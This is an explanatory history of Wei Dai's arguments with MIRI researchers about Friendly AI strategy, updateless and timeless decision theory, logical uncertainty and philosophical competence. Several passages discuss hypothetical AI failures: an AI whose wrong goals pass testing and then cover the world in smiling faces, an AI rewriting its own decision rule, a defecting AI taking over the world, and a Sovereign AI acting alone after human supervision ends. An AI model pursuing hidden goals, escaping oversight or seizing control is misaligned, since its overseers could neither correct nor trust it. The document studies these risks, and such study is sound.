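# Wei Dai's exchanges with MIRI researchers on decision theory and metaphilosophy, 2012–2016

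## Wei Dai, MIRI and the plan to build a Friendly AI

Between 2012 and 2016, the cryptography engineer Wei Dai argued publicly with researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about how to build an AI that is far more capable than people and still safe. MIRI, a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, wanted to work out the theory of such a machine and, if necessary, build one itself. Wei Dai agreed with MIRI that doing this carelessly would be dangerous, but he objected to its plan. Any such design has to contain answers to unsettled philosophical questions, and he thought a capable, well-meaning team could answer them wrongly and never notice. He also worried that the human values the machine would learn could already be corrupt, or could become so once powerful AI began to influence people.

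### The people and the forums

Wei Dai never held a post at MIRI. Programmers know him for Crypto++, a free library of encryption code, and b-money, a 1998 proposal for electronic cash that the Bitcoin paper cites. He wrote about AI as a volunteer, on mailing lists and in comment threads. His best-known contribution to the field is updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations.

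An early venue was SL4, a mailing list that Eliezer Yudkowsky set up to discuss the Singularity, the moment when technology produces minds smarter than ours. Wei Dai's website hosts an archive of the list. Most of the later arguments took place on LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and opened in 2009. From 2015, MIRI also ran the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum for mathematical work on how an ideal agent should reason, decide and trust its successors. MIRI calls this research agent foundations.

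The people who answered Wei Dai had different ties to MIRI. Yudkowsky had founded it as the Singularity Institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and was a research fellow there in 2013. Luke Muehlhauser was executive director from 2011 to 2015, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He announced the new name on 30 January 2013 in *We are now the "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" (MIRI)* (Muehlhauser, 2013). Carl Shulman, a staff researcher, worked on strategy, including how AI would develop and what people could usefully do about it at the time. Paul Christiano was a doctoral student at Berkeley who collaborated with MIRI. In November 2012, the four participants in the institute's first research workshop had produced a logic that can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, and Christiano spent part of 2013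 developing it.

Wei Dai was more than an outside critic. In *AI Risk and Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) opened a series on strategy with a question from Wei Dai: in what direction should we nudge the future to get a good outcome from an intelligence explosion, the runaway process in which an AI improves itself?

### Theory first, then perhaps a machine

By then, the institute had long planned to work out its theory before building an AI. In *The SIAI Voice* (2004), the Singularity Institute asked donors for a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky, arguing that his theory of Friendly AI had to be "sufficiently complete" before its AI project could responsibly begin. "Friendly AI" was the institute's term for a self-improving AI whose goals are good for humanity.

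To set those goals, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that the machine work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and then act on the wishes that converge. That June, in the SL4 exchange *Collective Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) described the AI as a process that defines itself as an approximation to that collective will, rather than one that surveys human wishes and then does something else with the results. He joked when announcing the idea that if he heard no objections before the Singularity, he would assume the entire human species was okay with it and go ahead (Foresight Institute, 2004).

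In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) wanted the AI to keep its values through a billion successive changes to its own code, with a guarantee that did not weaken along the way. He also refused to let programmers write in ideas they happened to like, such as libertarianism or socialism. The AI would have to derive the content of "good" from people, using a method the programmers had got right.

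In April 2013 MIRI (2013) announced that it would narrow its focus to research and cut back its public outreach. It sorted the open problems of Friendly AI into "math problems" and "philosophy problems". Math problems were those that could already be stated precisely, and the standard example was the Löbian obstacle. By Löb's theorem, a consistent and sufficiently strong formal system cannot prove that whatever it proves is true. A machine that insists on proving its successor's reasoning sound before handing over control therefore cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Philosophy problems were still too confusing for anyone to state properly, and MIRI's example was how to extrapolate human values.

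MIRI put mathematics first because good philosophical research was hard to buy, while a mathematician may take up a precisely stated problem without caring about AI. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on a draft result within hours. MIRI hoped that all the philosophy would eventually turn into mathematics, as had happened when Claude Shannon made information measurable and when Ray Solomonoff gave induction a formal definition. These precedents are real, but they are all successes, so they don't show how often such conversions fail or how long they usually take.

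MIRI's two leading figures, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, differed on whether MIRI would build a Friendly AI itself. Early in 2013 they rewrote the mission statement in its bylaws, and the new text appears in MIRI's *Friendly AI research as effective altruism* (2013). The institute's purpose was to make sure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence goes well. It would do research, raise awareness, advise others and, "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals". The words "as necessary" were a compromise. Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, or some functional equivalent of it, creating Friendly AI. Muehlhauser hoped this would never be necessary, and he noted that few people thought a non-profit had much chance of building such an AI first. He kept the option open because he feared that the world's elites would ignore the problem until a few decades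 before the first AI, leaving too little time to develop the mathematics comfortably.

### The strategy conversation of October 2013

The fullest account of the plan comes from a meeting on 27 October 2013. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three critics from effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources: Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral biophysicist there. MIRI (2014) published a summary of the disagreements, in which Steinhardt and Yudkowsky each supplied their own wording. The 62-page transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, is an edited paraphrase, so it only approximates the speakers' words.

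Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not handling the problem, so the mission was to "just go do it". He had little hope that results handed to some AI project thirty years later, on the eve of disaster, would make its system safe, because safety had to be built in from the start. The work did not have to happen "in MIRI's basement", but it did have to happen in a project far more worried than any that then existed. MIRI was therefore gathering people to do research rather than to influence others. It is fair to say that in 2013 Yudkowsky planned for MIRI, or a group very like it, to build a Friendly AI. Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, still describes the plan of those years as building a world-altering Friendly AI.

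Yudkowsky also described how the project would end. People would check the system throughout its development and press the Run button only once a well-defined calculation showed that more human supervision would make the result worse. The machine would then act by itself, as a Sovereign AI, which acts across the whole world on its own judgement of what is good. MIRI only later moved towards the aim of a Task AI, which is built for a limited job that its operators choose.

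Steinhardt asked why values should be harder to get right than beliefs, since a machine might learn both. Yudkowsky's answer explains most of the worry about philosophy. If a machine believes that things fall upwards, its predictions fail, and it can use its sound parts to find the faulty one. "Reality bites back", as he put it. If a tenth of its goals are wrong, no prediction fails, so the machine can't use the other nine tenths to detect the error. It keeps working just as well, but towards an outcome that differs slightly or grotesquely from the intended one.

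He illustrated this with an AI that makes people happy and can do so only by making them smile. It passes ten thousand tests, then becomes powerful enough to cover the world in smiling faces directly, and does so. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible, since a system with such a crude model of people would be unlikely to become capable enough to be dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that the AI's model of people was fine, but the programmers had misread its goal, and they could not discover the mistake through testing because the AI never had that much power during the tests.

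### Why the design needed philosophy

Much of the meeting was about whether a clever machine would pick up the right concepts anyway. The test case was whether Terri Schiavo, an American woman in a persistent vegetative state whose family fought in court over whether to keep her alive, was still a person. Yudkowsky distinguished categories that a mind forms because they help it predict things from categories that it forms because it cares about something. A machine can predict everything about Schiavo's body and the court case without deciding whether she is a person, so it need not draw the line where we would, or where we ought to.

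All three visitors disagreed. Steinhardt argued that a machine which predicts human behaviour will need our concepts, including "person". Yudkowsky answered that the concept it needs for prediction is "whatever humans will agree to", which includes every method of fooling them. By the end their views were closer than this suggests, because Steinhardt granted that a person's actual desires might be one concept among a thousand in the machine, with nothing to mark it as special. In that case somebody still has to know which concept is the right one and point the machine to it.

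A harder question is how to tell moral progress from moral error. Extrapolating human values means following people's views as they would change, and views change for bad reasons as well as good. Steinhardt listed some ways a machine might win a person's agreement: rational deliberation, an emotional appeal, or zapping the cortex. The last is easy to rule out, but other cases are harder. One person might give up a defence of slavery after a long argument, and another might adopt a sect's creed after a year of isolation. Both would sincerely prefer their new views, so asking them would not show which change was progress. The designers need a standard for which changes count. Value corruption is a change that fails this standard because manipulation, error or pressure caused it and sound reflection would not endorse it. Value drift is a shift over time in which values hold power in the world.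 It can occur without anybody changing their mind, for instance when ruthless groups outcompete scrupulous ones.

The textbook rule for making decisions is to maximise expected utility, which means weighting the value of each outcome by its probability and picking the action with the highest total. People do not follow this rule. They feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain, a pattern that psychologists describe in prospect theory. A machine designed only to manipulate people only needs to copy the pattern. Yudkowsky said that a Friendly AI has to work out what a person would want without it, and he called this a very elementary case. Even this case requires a judgement about whether the stronger reaction to losses is a mistake to correct or part of what the person values.

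A Friendly AI also needs a rule for making choices, and the textbook rule fails in cases that are ordinary for software. For example, two copies of a program deciding whether to cooperate with each other will make the same choice, but the usual analysis treats their choices as independent. UDT is an attempt to handle such cases. A related problem is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that a reasoner could work out from what it already knows but has not yet computed, such as a distant digit of pi. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner has no such uncertainty.

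Last, an agent has to reason about its own place in the world. Yudkowsky's example was "quantum suicide", a thought experiment in which a device kills its user with probability one half each time it runs. An onlooker should expect the user to survive ten rounds about once in a thousand trials. But on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch, so there is always a branch where the user is alive to see the next round. Should she expect to survive? Running the experiment does not settle the question, because it is also disputed whether her survival counts as evidence. Yudkowsky conceded that this looks like a question about facts and that nobody knows how to update on it. Muehlhauser also warned that designers who hard-code one formal method of induction may leave the machine unable to represent some true hypotheses.

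In all these cases, a wrong answer produces no crash or failed forecast to reveal the mistake. This explains Wei Dai's interest in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical problems are and what makes a way of solving them reliable, and in philosophical competence, the ability of a person or an AI to reach correct answers to them. Without such feedback, confidence in an answer has to come from the method or from the track record. Judging by the track record of similar attempts rather than the details of the case is called taking the outside view, and philosophy's track record is poor.

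Karnofsky accepted that people would have to solve the philosophical problems, but he thought it odd to attempt them by pure theory before better AI supplied better tools and something to experiment on. Yudkowsky doubted that there would be time, since AI development might be fast and hard to control. He also doubted that anyone could make an AI that was both safe and extremely helpful with such problems. He did allow for a halfway stage, in which a team believes it knows what the full design looks like but doesn't trust itself to get it right on the first try, so it builds something weaker with humans in the loop. He said the team should use that system to get out of the halfway stage, not to start optimising the galaxy.

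### The objection of 2004

Wei Dai had opposed the plan long before this. In a footnote to his 2025 essay, he quotes what he wrote in 2004, when the institute was still raising money for Yudkowsky's salary. He suggested that the institute might do more good by "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI" and exploring other approaches to the Singularity, such as studying human cognition and planning for intelligence amplification (using technology to make people smarter) once the means became available.

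Wei Dai credits the idea of getting there through enhanced humans to the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who had described it in 1993. By 2011 Wei Dai had a more definite version: use cloning or embryo selection to raise the number of people at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, and try to delay all significant AI work until they were old enough to do the research. He thought this plan had better odds of success and that, if it went wrong, the future would be more likely to still reflect human values to some degree.

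Yudkowsky had considered augmentation and had not dismissed it. He wrote that he had no strong confidence that Friendly AI was easier or safer, and that he might switch jobs if a better technique turned up. So the two were not far apart in their stated views, though all the institute's technical effort went into Friendly AI. The other half of the advice, publicity, has a drawback that Wei Dai's own essay illustrates. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, first encountered the idea of general AI in a talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Yudkowsky was not yet warning anybody then, but people who hear how dangerous a technology could be also learn how powerful it could be.

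MIRI never had a worked-out argument that its own approach was the best one, and its director, Muehlhauser, knew this. Writing for MIRI in 2013, he set out the case for its work in five steps, in a form that the philosopher Nick Beckstead had suggested. The fourth step, which Wei Dai had questioned nine years earlier, was that Friendly AI research is the most promising way to make the arrival of machine intelligence go better. Muehlhauser called this the most dubious and least explored part of the argument.

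## Updateless decision theory and the problems it left open, 2009–2013

Wei Dai contributed more to decision theory than to any other part of the Friendly AI plan, but he was never sure that his contribution was right. In 2009 members of LessWrong kept discussing a "timeless decision theory" that Yudkowsky had not yet published. On 13 August Wei Dai stopped waiting and posted *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which combined ideas from the forum with a few of his own into what was later called updateless decision theory (UDT).

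Both men wanted to replace causal decision theory, under which an agent picks the act that would cause the best results. The standard case against it is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor, whom LessWrong's writers call Omega, sets out an open box containing a thousand dollars and a closed box. Omega has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected you to take only that one, and nothing if it expected you to take both. A causal decision-maker reasons that the million is either already there or not, so it takes both boxes and leaves with a thousand dollars, while anyone who predictably takes only the closed box leaves with a million. An AI could face real versions of this problem, since other programs may be able to read its code.

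### Choosing what a program returns

Wei Dai treats the agent as a program, S. Its input X is a string containing everything the agent remembers and perceives, and its output Y is the decision. He then works out what follows logically if S returns Y on input X rather than something else. Any program that calls S with that input will receive Y. A program that never calls S can also depend on it, if it calls a different routine that always gives the same answers, or one that returns only the first bit of S's answer. Dai treats the physical universe as a very large program that runs S. The agent influences the universe by determining what S returns, and if Omega has predicted the agent by running S, the same output determines the prediction.

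The agent does not know which program its universe is. Its designers therefore give it a list of candidate programs and a utility function U, which scores every combined history E of how those programs might run. In the simplest case U amounts to a prior probability for each program, multiplied by the value of what happens in it. S also needs what Wei Dai calls a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that estimates how likely each history is if S returns a given output. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes this subroutine as M and the expected utility of an output as

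EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

where the sum runs over all histories E. The agent returns the Y with the highest total.

Under this formula, the agent never revises its prior. An ordinary Bayesian who sees a coin land heads rules out tails and rescales the probabilities of the remaining possibilities. A UDT agent keeps every program at its original weight and ignores those that its current output cannot affect.

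Most of the time this makes no difference. One of Wei Dai's examples is an urn with five red and five white balls. The agent states the probability that the next ball is red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. A Bayesian says one half and then, after a red ball, four ninths. The UDT agent looks for the rule with the best average score over all possible orders of the balls, and that rule gives the same probabilities.

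Wei Dai acknowledged that the formula left hard problems unsolved. Nobody knew how to build M, the mathematical intuition, because there was no satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty, or how to specify U by translating human preferences into preferences about programs. He called expected utility a placeholder until someone found the right way to handle uncertainty about mathematics. He also suggested that the default list of programs should cover every mathematical structure, since we can't rule out the cosmologist Max Tegmark's idea that all of them physically exist. An AI of this kind would "optimize" whatever parts of mathematics depend on its decisions. Using the formula therefore commits an AI's designers to views about what exists and what matters.

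### Paying after the coin has landed

UDT and its rivals disagree about counterfactual mugging, a problem that Vladimir Nesov introduced on LessWrong in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for 100 dollars. If it lands tails, Omega gives you 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed heads. You have to decide whether to pay after learning that the coin landed heads.

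Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 (half of −$100 plus half of $10,000), and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. Once you know the result, paying costs $100 and brings in nothing.

Wei Dai wrote the problem as a short program in which the AI starts with $100. An AI disposed to pay ends with $0 after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050, while one disposed to refuse ends with $100 either way. The gap is again $4,950. The UDT agent pays because its answer in the heads case also fixes Omega's prediction in the tails case, which it still gives full weight. Even if Omega is fallible, paying is better on average at these stakes as long as Omega is more than one percentage point more likely to predict "will pay" for an agent disposed to pay than for one disposed to refuse.

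According to the LessWrong reference article *Updateless Decision Theory*, causal decision theory and its main rival, evidential decision theory (pick the act that would be the best news about the world), both lead an agent to refuse Omega when it demands payment. Yet the same agent would see the value of agreeing to pay if asked before the toss. An AI with either theory therefore has a motive to rewrite its own decision rule before the coin lands, and self-modification is risky in a machine whose designers want its behaviour to stay predictable.

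One can still think that refusing is right. The coin did land heads, nobody is going to receive 10,000 dollars, and the person who pays gives up money for the sake of a world she knows isn't real. Defenders of UDT tend to answer that the numbers in the prior express how much the agent cares about each possible world, not beliefs that evidence should change, and that seeing the coin is no reason to care less about the other world. Somebody who takes probabilities to be beliefs need not accept this. But a designer who chooses the AI's policy before any coins are tossed has no such reason to hesitate, since paying is plainly the better policy at that point.

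### Timeless decision theory

Six days after Wei Dai's post, Yudkowsky summarized his own theory in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). Wei Dai had asked him why he hadn't mentioned earlier that the theory was mainly about logical uncertainty, which would have saved people a lot of guessing. Under timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent chooses as though it controls the logical output of the computation it is carrying out.

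To apply it, the agent draws a causal graph, a diagram of which facts depend on which. Alongside physical events, the graph has nodes for the unknown results of known computations, and one of these is the agent's own decision. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009) gives the rule as a formula. The agent picks the action A that maximises

Σ U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

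over the possible outcomes O, where the box and arrow stand for "if it were so, then".

In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision-maker imagines changing only the physical act of reaching for the boxes, not the source code that produces the act and that Omega inspected. It therefore calculates that the million dollars are as likely to be there whatever it does. The TDT agent imagines the computation itself having a different output. Omega's prediction depends on the same computation, so in that imagined case the contents of the box change too, and the agent takes one box. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) argued that causal and evidential decision-makers would themselves choose to imitate a timeless one on a large class of problems if they had the option.

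Both theories treat a decision as a fact about what a computation returns. UDT doesn't use the causal graph, but the bigger difference is in the last three words of Yudkowsky's formula. A TDT agent takes the rest of the universe as given, including how the coin landed. In counterfactual mugging, it has already discarded the tails case when it compares paying with refusing, so it refuses. The *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a later discussion between researchers at MIRI and Open Philanthropy, gives this as the reason UDT and functional decision theory replaced TDT. (Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares introduced "functional decision theory" in 2017 as an umbrella term for UDT-like approaches.) MIRI thus came to agree with Wei Dai about whether to update.

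Neither theory settled what happens when different agents meet. The test case was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the comments under his 2009 post, Wei Dai imagined Omega asking two people to each design an AI. The AIs take some single-player tests, such as Newcomb's problem, then play one round of the prisoner's dilemma without access to each other's code. Each designer receives her AI's total score.

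Wei Dai thought that two people in this position would defect, so they would want AIs that defect. But if both AIs run TDT and know it, they should cooperate, so the designers would have to add an exception to the theory. He took the need for an exception as a sign that something was missing. He briefly tried a rule with no exceptions: for each input, do what your creator would have written for it in a giant lookup table. He conjectured that if the creator was a causal decision-maker, such an AI would take one box in Newcomb's problem and still defect against the other AI.

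Yudkowsky replied that a TDT agent cooperates with another TDT agent only if its own choice to cooperate makes the other's cooperation sufficiently more likely, given the payoffs. If the other agent's designer has probably slipped in an exception, the TDT agent will defect. He added that Wei Dai was already assuming a connection between the players by expecting them all to reason their way to the same choice.

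Another member thought that two people skilled enough to build such AIs would cooperate. Wei Dai answered with the example of a player whose brain lesion makes him defect without harming his ability as a programmer. He would take everyone else's money, and if he built his AI to defect while the others built theirs to cooperate, it would take over the world. The other member replied that this man just got lucky, and that nobody can follow his example without deciding to defect, which is the choice in dispute. The disagreement depended on how strongly two separate people's choices are correlated. The answer is easy for exact copies, but neither Yudkowsky nor Wei Dai had a way to calculate it for two clever strangers.

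### Two copies that have to disagree

In February 2010 Wei Dai used exact copies in a counterexample to his own formula. Omega tells you that it has just copied you and given each copy a number, 1 or 2. Your number is 1. Each copy chooses option A or option B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets 10 dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

The original formula, now called UDT1, compares outputs for one input at a time. Copy 1 has to work out what choosing A would imply about copy 2. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, so both options are worth nothing, which can't be right. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A, so both options are worth 10 dollars and copy 1 might as well return A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also returns A, so they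 both get nothing.

Wei Dai's repair, UDT1.1, has the agent choose a whole policy. It sets its input aside, considers every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and picks the best one. Only then does it look up what that mapping prescribes for the input it actually has. In this example there are four mappings: always A, always B, A for copy 1 and B for copy 2, or the reverse. Each of the last two earns 10 dollars per copy. They tie, but both copies run the same code and break the tie in the same way, so they settle on the same mapping and then act differently under it. In McAllister's notation, a mapping f takes the place of the input and the output:

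EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

This is the version that matches the usual description of UDT as following the best policy, and MIRI's later papers took up the idea as "policy selection". It is impractical as a procedure because there are too many mappings to compare. Two possible outputs and ten possible inputs already give 1,024, and a real agent's input is its entire memory. This version defines what an ideal agent would do, but not how a real agent should approximate it.

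Some readers thought the example was trivial, since anyone would match 1 with A and 2 with B. Wei Dai answered that they were explaining how they would decide, when the task was to design an algorithm that solves this problem along with every other problem it might face. He had a point, because the obvious matching comes from habits that another agent may not share. One reader asked what would happen if Omega labelled the players with a spade and a club, and readers argued briefly over which suit comes first. Someone counted web pages and found 4,090 that listed spades first and 2,950 that listed clubs first.

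The repair works easily if all the agents have the same code and the same preferences. Wei Dai had hoped that agents with different preferences would reach a fair outcome if each pursued its own and took account of the logical links between their choices. But these links had proved too weak even between an agent and its copy. He suggested that the problem might have to be solved from the top down, by specifying a fair way to merge preferences and working out how to get agents to join.

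### Paperclips, staples and a digit of pi

Two years later Wei Dai found a difficulty with merging as well. In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), you are an AI that wants only to maximise paperclips. Omega tells you that it has calculated the millionth digit of pi, which is odd, and has therefore given you control of a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, Omega would have made a universe that can produce 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples, and given it to an AI that wants only staples. You check the digit, and it is odd. Then the staples maximiser arrives and asks you to hand over control. It argues that before you knew the digit, you would have wanted a deal in which whichever of you controlled the universe gave it to the other.

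It is right about what you would have wanted. These are the paperclips you get under each arrangement:

| Millionth digit of pi | Each keeps control | Each hands over control |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | 10²⁰ |
| Odd | 10¹⁰ | 0 |
| Average, if both are equally likely | 5 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10¹⁹ |

The deal looks ten billion times better if you don't know the digit, but once you know it, taking the deal means giving up every paperclip you could have made.

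The problem has the same structure as counterfactual mugging, where UDT recommends paying, except that it depends on a digit of pi, which could not have been different, rather than a coin that could have landed either way. Wei Dai's first version of UDT, UDT1, does not update on observations but does use whatever mathematics the agent can work out, so a UDT1 agent that has computed the digit keeps the universe. If the agent should instead honour a deal it would have made without knowing the millionth digit, Wei Dai asked, what about deals it would have made without knowing the first digit, or without knowing that 1 + 1 = 2? And if it should keep the universe, was it also wrong to want the deal before it knew the digit?

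He gave a more practical version in which two people building an AI together have to agree on its goals. They could fix the weight of each person's goals now, but the weights will probably look wrong once they learn how powerful the AI is and how efficiently it can serve each of them. They could instead have the AI set the weights later using a formal bargaining rule. That uses better information, but it loses any trade that appeals to both sides only while neither knows who will come out ahead. Or they could have the AI bargain as if it knew even less than they do now.

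One respondent argued for keeping the universe, because agents that want to coordinate should reason from the knowledge they share, and both agents here know the digit. An agent that sees how a coin landed learns which of several possible worlds it is in, and the others still count. A mathematical fact, however, determines which worlds are possible at all. A world where the digit is even is impossible, so the staples maximiser has nothing to offer and you "take the whole pie".

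Wei Dai then moved the decision earlier. Suppose Omega describes the set-up before you have the computing power to find the digit, and offers to replace you with an AI that would later hand over the universe. At that point, accepting gives you an even chance of 10²⁰ paperclips instead of an even chance of 10¹⁰. A UDT1 agent would accept, so it would rewrite itself to avoid its own later decision, which is the fault UDT was supposed to fix. He also had in mind UDT2, in which the agent chooses the next program to run rather than the next output. A UDT2 agent would hand over the universe without rewriting itself, but that was also wrong if keeping the universe was correct. The respondent conceded that he no longer knew the right answer, said he had changed his mind back, and then withdrew that too. Wei Dai said he was in a similar state.

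*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a post of March 2012, set out the argument for honouring the deal using a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin is the parity of the millionth digit of pi. An AI that can't yet compute the digit has to write a successor that can, and the successor will face Omega. The AI decides only whether the successor pays when asked, which amounts to accepting or declining a bet that wins 10,000 dollars on one parity and loses 100 on the other. At even odds the bet is worth 4,950 dollars, so the AI writes a successor that pays. If an agent with a good decision theory always does what it would have committed itself to doing, then an agent that has known the digit all along should pay too. It would need a fixed "logical prior" and would have to keep caring about worlds it can prove impossible.

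Having the successor compute the digit first and act on the result doesn't help, because Omega asks for money only on one parity, so the request already reveals the parity. A better objection is that the problem may be ill-defined. When Omega hands out the prize, it has to predict what the agent would have done after checking that the digit had the other parity, which no correct check could have shown. One proposal was that Omega should count the agent as a payer if "the other parity implies that the agent pays" has a much shorter proof than "the other parity implies that the agent refuses". UDT needed a rule for handling such impossible suppositions anyway.

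Further replies to *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* tried to limit how much an agent should disregard. One suggestion was that it might matter how Omega chose the digit. If Omega picked a position in pi by a random physical process and the digit there happened to be odd, it picked an even one in other worlds, and the case for cooperating is the same as with an ordinary coin. Another suggestion was that an AI should keep its programmers' state of ignorance. If they don't know the millionth digit when they write the AI, it should honour deals that depend on that digit, but it can ignore deals that depend on the first digit, which they do know.

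Someone writing an AI can use the programmers' ignorance as the answer, but it is arbitrary. The same team with a faster computer, or another month to think, would produce a machine that honours different deals. This answer also doesn't tell people what to do themselves, because a person has no moment of programming to refer back to. A commenter on the March post said this was why Wei Dai's version of the question was so much harder, since he wanted to know which decision theory he himself should follow.

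### The workshop of September 2013

These puzzles were still unresolved when MIRI held a week-long workshop on the foundations of decision theory from 7 to 13 September 2013. The announcement (MIRI, 2013) named eleven confirmed participants, of whom only Yudkowsky came from MIRI. The others included Christiano, Wei Dai (listed as "independent"), and Gary Drescher, an independent researcher who had worked on similar ideas.

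At least one LessWrong reader was surprised to see Wei Dai's name and asked whether he wasn't worried about throwing fuel on the fire. Wei Dai thought MIRI's research could bring dangerous AI nearer. Before the institute became MIRI, he had written that he had mostly stopped working on decision theory because it seemed to help unfriendly AI as much as Friendly AI. He replied that he was human and had conflicting motives, and was really curious where the participants would take the subject. He did not expect to learn much about their competence, which he thought he could judge from their writing and an earlier workshop. But he hoped MIRI's people might take his criticisms of their strategy more seriously if he made them in person.

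He had also grown less sure of the theory that had earned him the invitation. In the weeks before the workshop, he told Yudkowsky that treating decisions as logical facts, as both TDT and UDT do, seemed a step in the right direction, but that its unresolved paradoxes made him wonder "if there isn't a fundamentally different approach that makes more sense". He noted that Drescher was not convinced either and was still looking for alternatives. Wei Dai had found several of the theory's failures himself, and its hardest problem had by then been unsolved for more than a year.

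The workshop made some headway on that problem. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes ideas that came mostly from Christiano and the guest who wrote the notes, and that built on Wei Dai's. They wanted the agent to pay in a counterfactual mugging that depends on a digit of pi, as its less capable creator would have wished, but to calculate the digit if somebody offers it a plain bet on it. This requires a logical prior that gives weight to theories that are contradictory but that the creator could not have known to be so.

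Their first attempt built up theories one axiom at a time, checking only that there was no short proof of a contradiction. This could get stuck because sometimes both an axiom and its negation lead quickly to a contradiction. Their next attempt scored complete theories by how many consistency checks each one passed. A supposition then counted as implying everything implied by the best-scoring theory that contained it. Under that definition, ordinary arithmetic implied both that arithmetic is consistent and that it isn't.

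The third attempt generated random proofs in a theory, with a probability that depended on their length, and threw out the invalid ones. Of the valid proofs that started from an action and ended in some statement about utility, the share that ended in a particular value was the probability that the action yields that utility. These shares add up to one even if the theory is contradictory. So an agent can give weight both to ordinary arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is even" and to ordinary arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is odd", and average over the two.

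Such an agent would still have accepted a plain bet on the digit without calculating it. To prevent this, the group borrowed the central idea of Wei Dai's UDT2 and had the agent choose a program to run. A program that calculates the digit and accepts only a winning bet does well under both theories, so the agent runs it. In the counterfactual mugging, calculating brings no advantage, so the agent runs a program that pays. The notes call the result UDT1.5 rather than give it a whole version number, because it might turn out to be wrong.

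UDT1.5 gives the desired answers if the agent has a suitable prior, but choosing that prior raises Wei Dai's 2012 question again. An agent that gives weight to both parities of the billionth digit will honour bargains that depend on that parity. If it also gives weight to theories in which 2 + 2 = 5, it will honour bargains with those worlds too. The workshop ended without a rule for deciding which falsehoods the prior should include.

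## Could a small team know that its philosophy was right? The arguments of 2012 and 2013

Everyone at the workshop could see that the theory was unfinished, but Wei Dai worried more about problems that a team would wrongly believe it had solved. The choice of a logical prior is only one of many philosophical decisions in designing a Friendly AI. A machine built on a wrong choice could run as smoothly as one built on the right one, so somebody would have to notice the mistake by thinking about it. In 2012 and 2013, Wei Dai repeatedly asked MIRI who would notice such mistakes.

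Wei Dai thought the institute was short of the skill it needed most, good philosophical intuition. In 2008 Yudkowsky had written that his next problems would require more mathematics than he had used so far. Three years later Wei Dai asked whether he still thought so. The main problems looked philosophical to Wei Dai, because most of the time nobody knew how to approach them, let alone had a mathematical question whose answer would make everything clear. He thought philosophical intuition was perhaps the rarest ability the work required, since nobody knew how to teach it or spot it in young people.

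### A team with one philosopher

The institute seemed to be planning a team of mathematicians with one philosopher, Yudkowsky. Wei Dai asked why it did not aim for equal numbers of each, or look for both skills in every recruit. He thought that if the institute didn't expect to find a second person like Yudkowsky, that was reason enough not to form a team.

Dai returned to the subject in 2012, writing that, as he understood it, Yudkowsky did not expect to find another researcher with similar philosophical competence and meant to solve the main philosophical problems himself. Yudkowsky answered that he certainly intended to recruit, and that Christiano "ain't half bad", but that philosophical talent was much harder to recruit than mathematical talent. If he had to resolve it all himself, he "wouldn't flinch from trying". He expected the philosophy to be easier than the rest of the work, though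 he allowed that this might only reflect his own strengths. In his experience, the answer to a philosophical confusion usually seemed fairly straightforward once he had it.

Wei Dai asked how the others would catch the mistakes of the team's only philosopher. He didn't trust Yudkowsky's confusion as a guide to where the problems were, or think a problem was solved just because Yudkowsky no longer felt confused about it. Christiano's involvement reassured him, and he said that further recruits might resolve his concern. But Yudkowsky's readiness to proceed alone suggested to him that Yudkowsky wasn't worried enough about making philosophical mistakes.

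One reader objected that no better policy was available, since zero people won't make fewer mistakes than one person. This objection holds only if somebody has to build the machine. Wei Dai quoted Shulman, who expected a well-chosen team to adopt very high standards of proof and to abandon any design it could not show to be safe. Shulman thought the main effect of this discipline would be that the team built nothing in cases where it would otherwise have built a dangerous AI. Wei Dai applied the same standard to philosophy. He thought a team should not go ahead without high confidence in the philosophy behind its design, and that a team with one philosopher could never reach that confidence.

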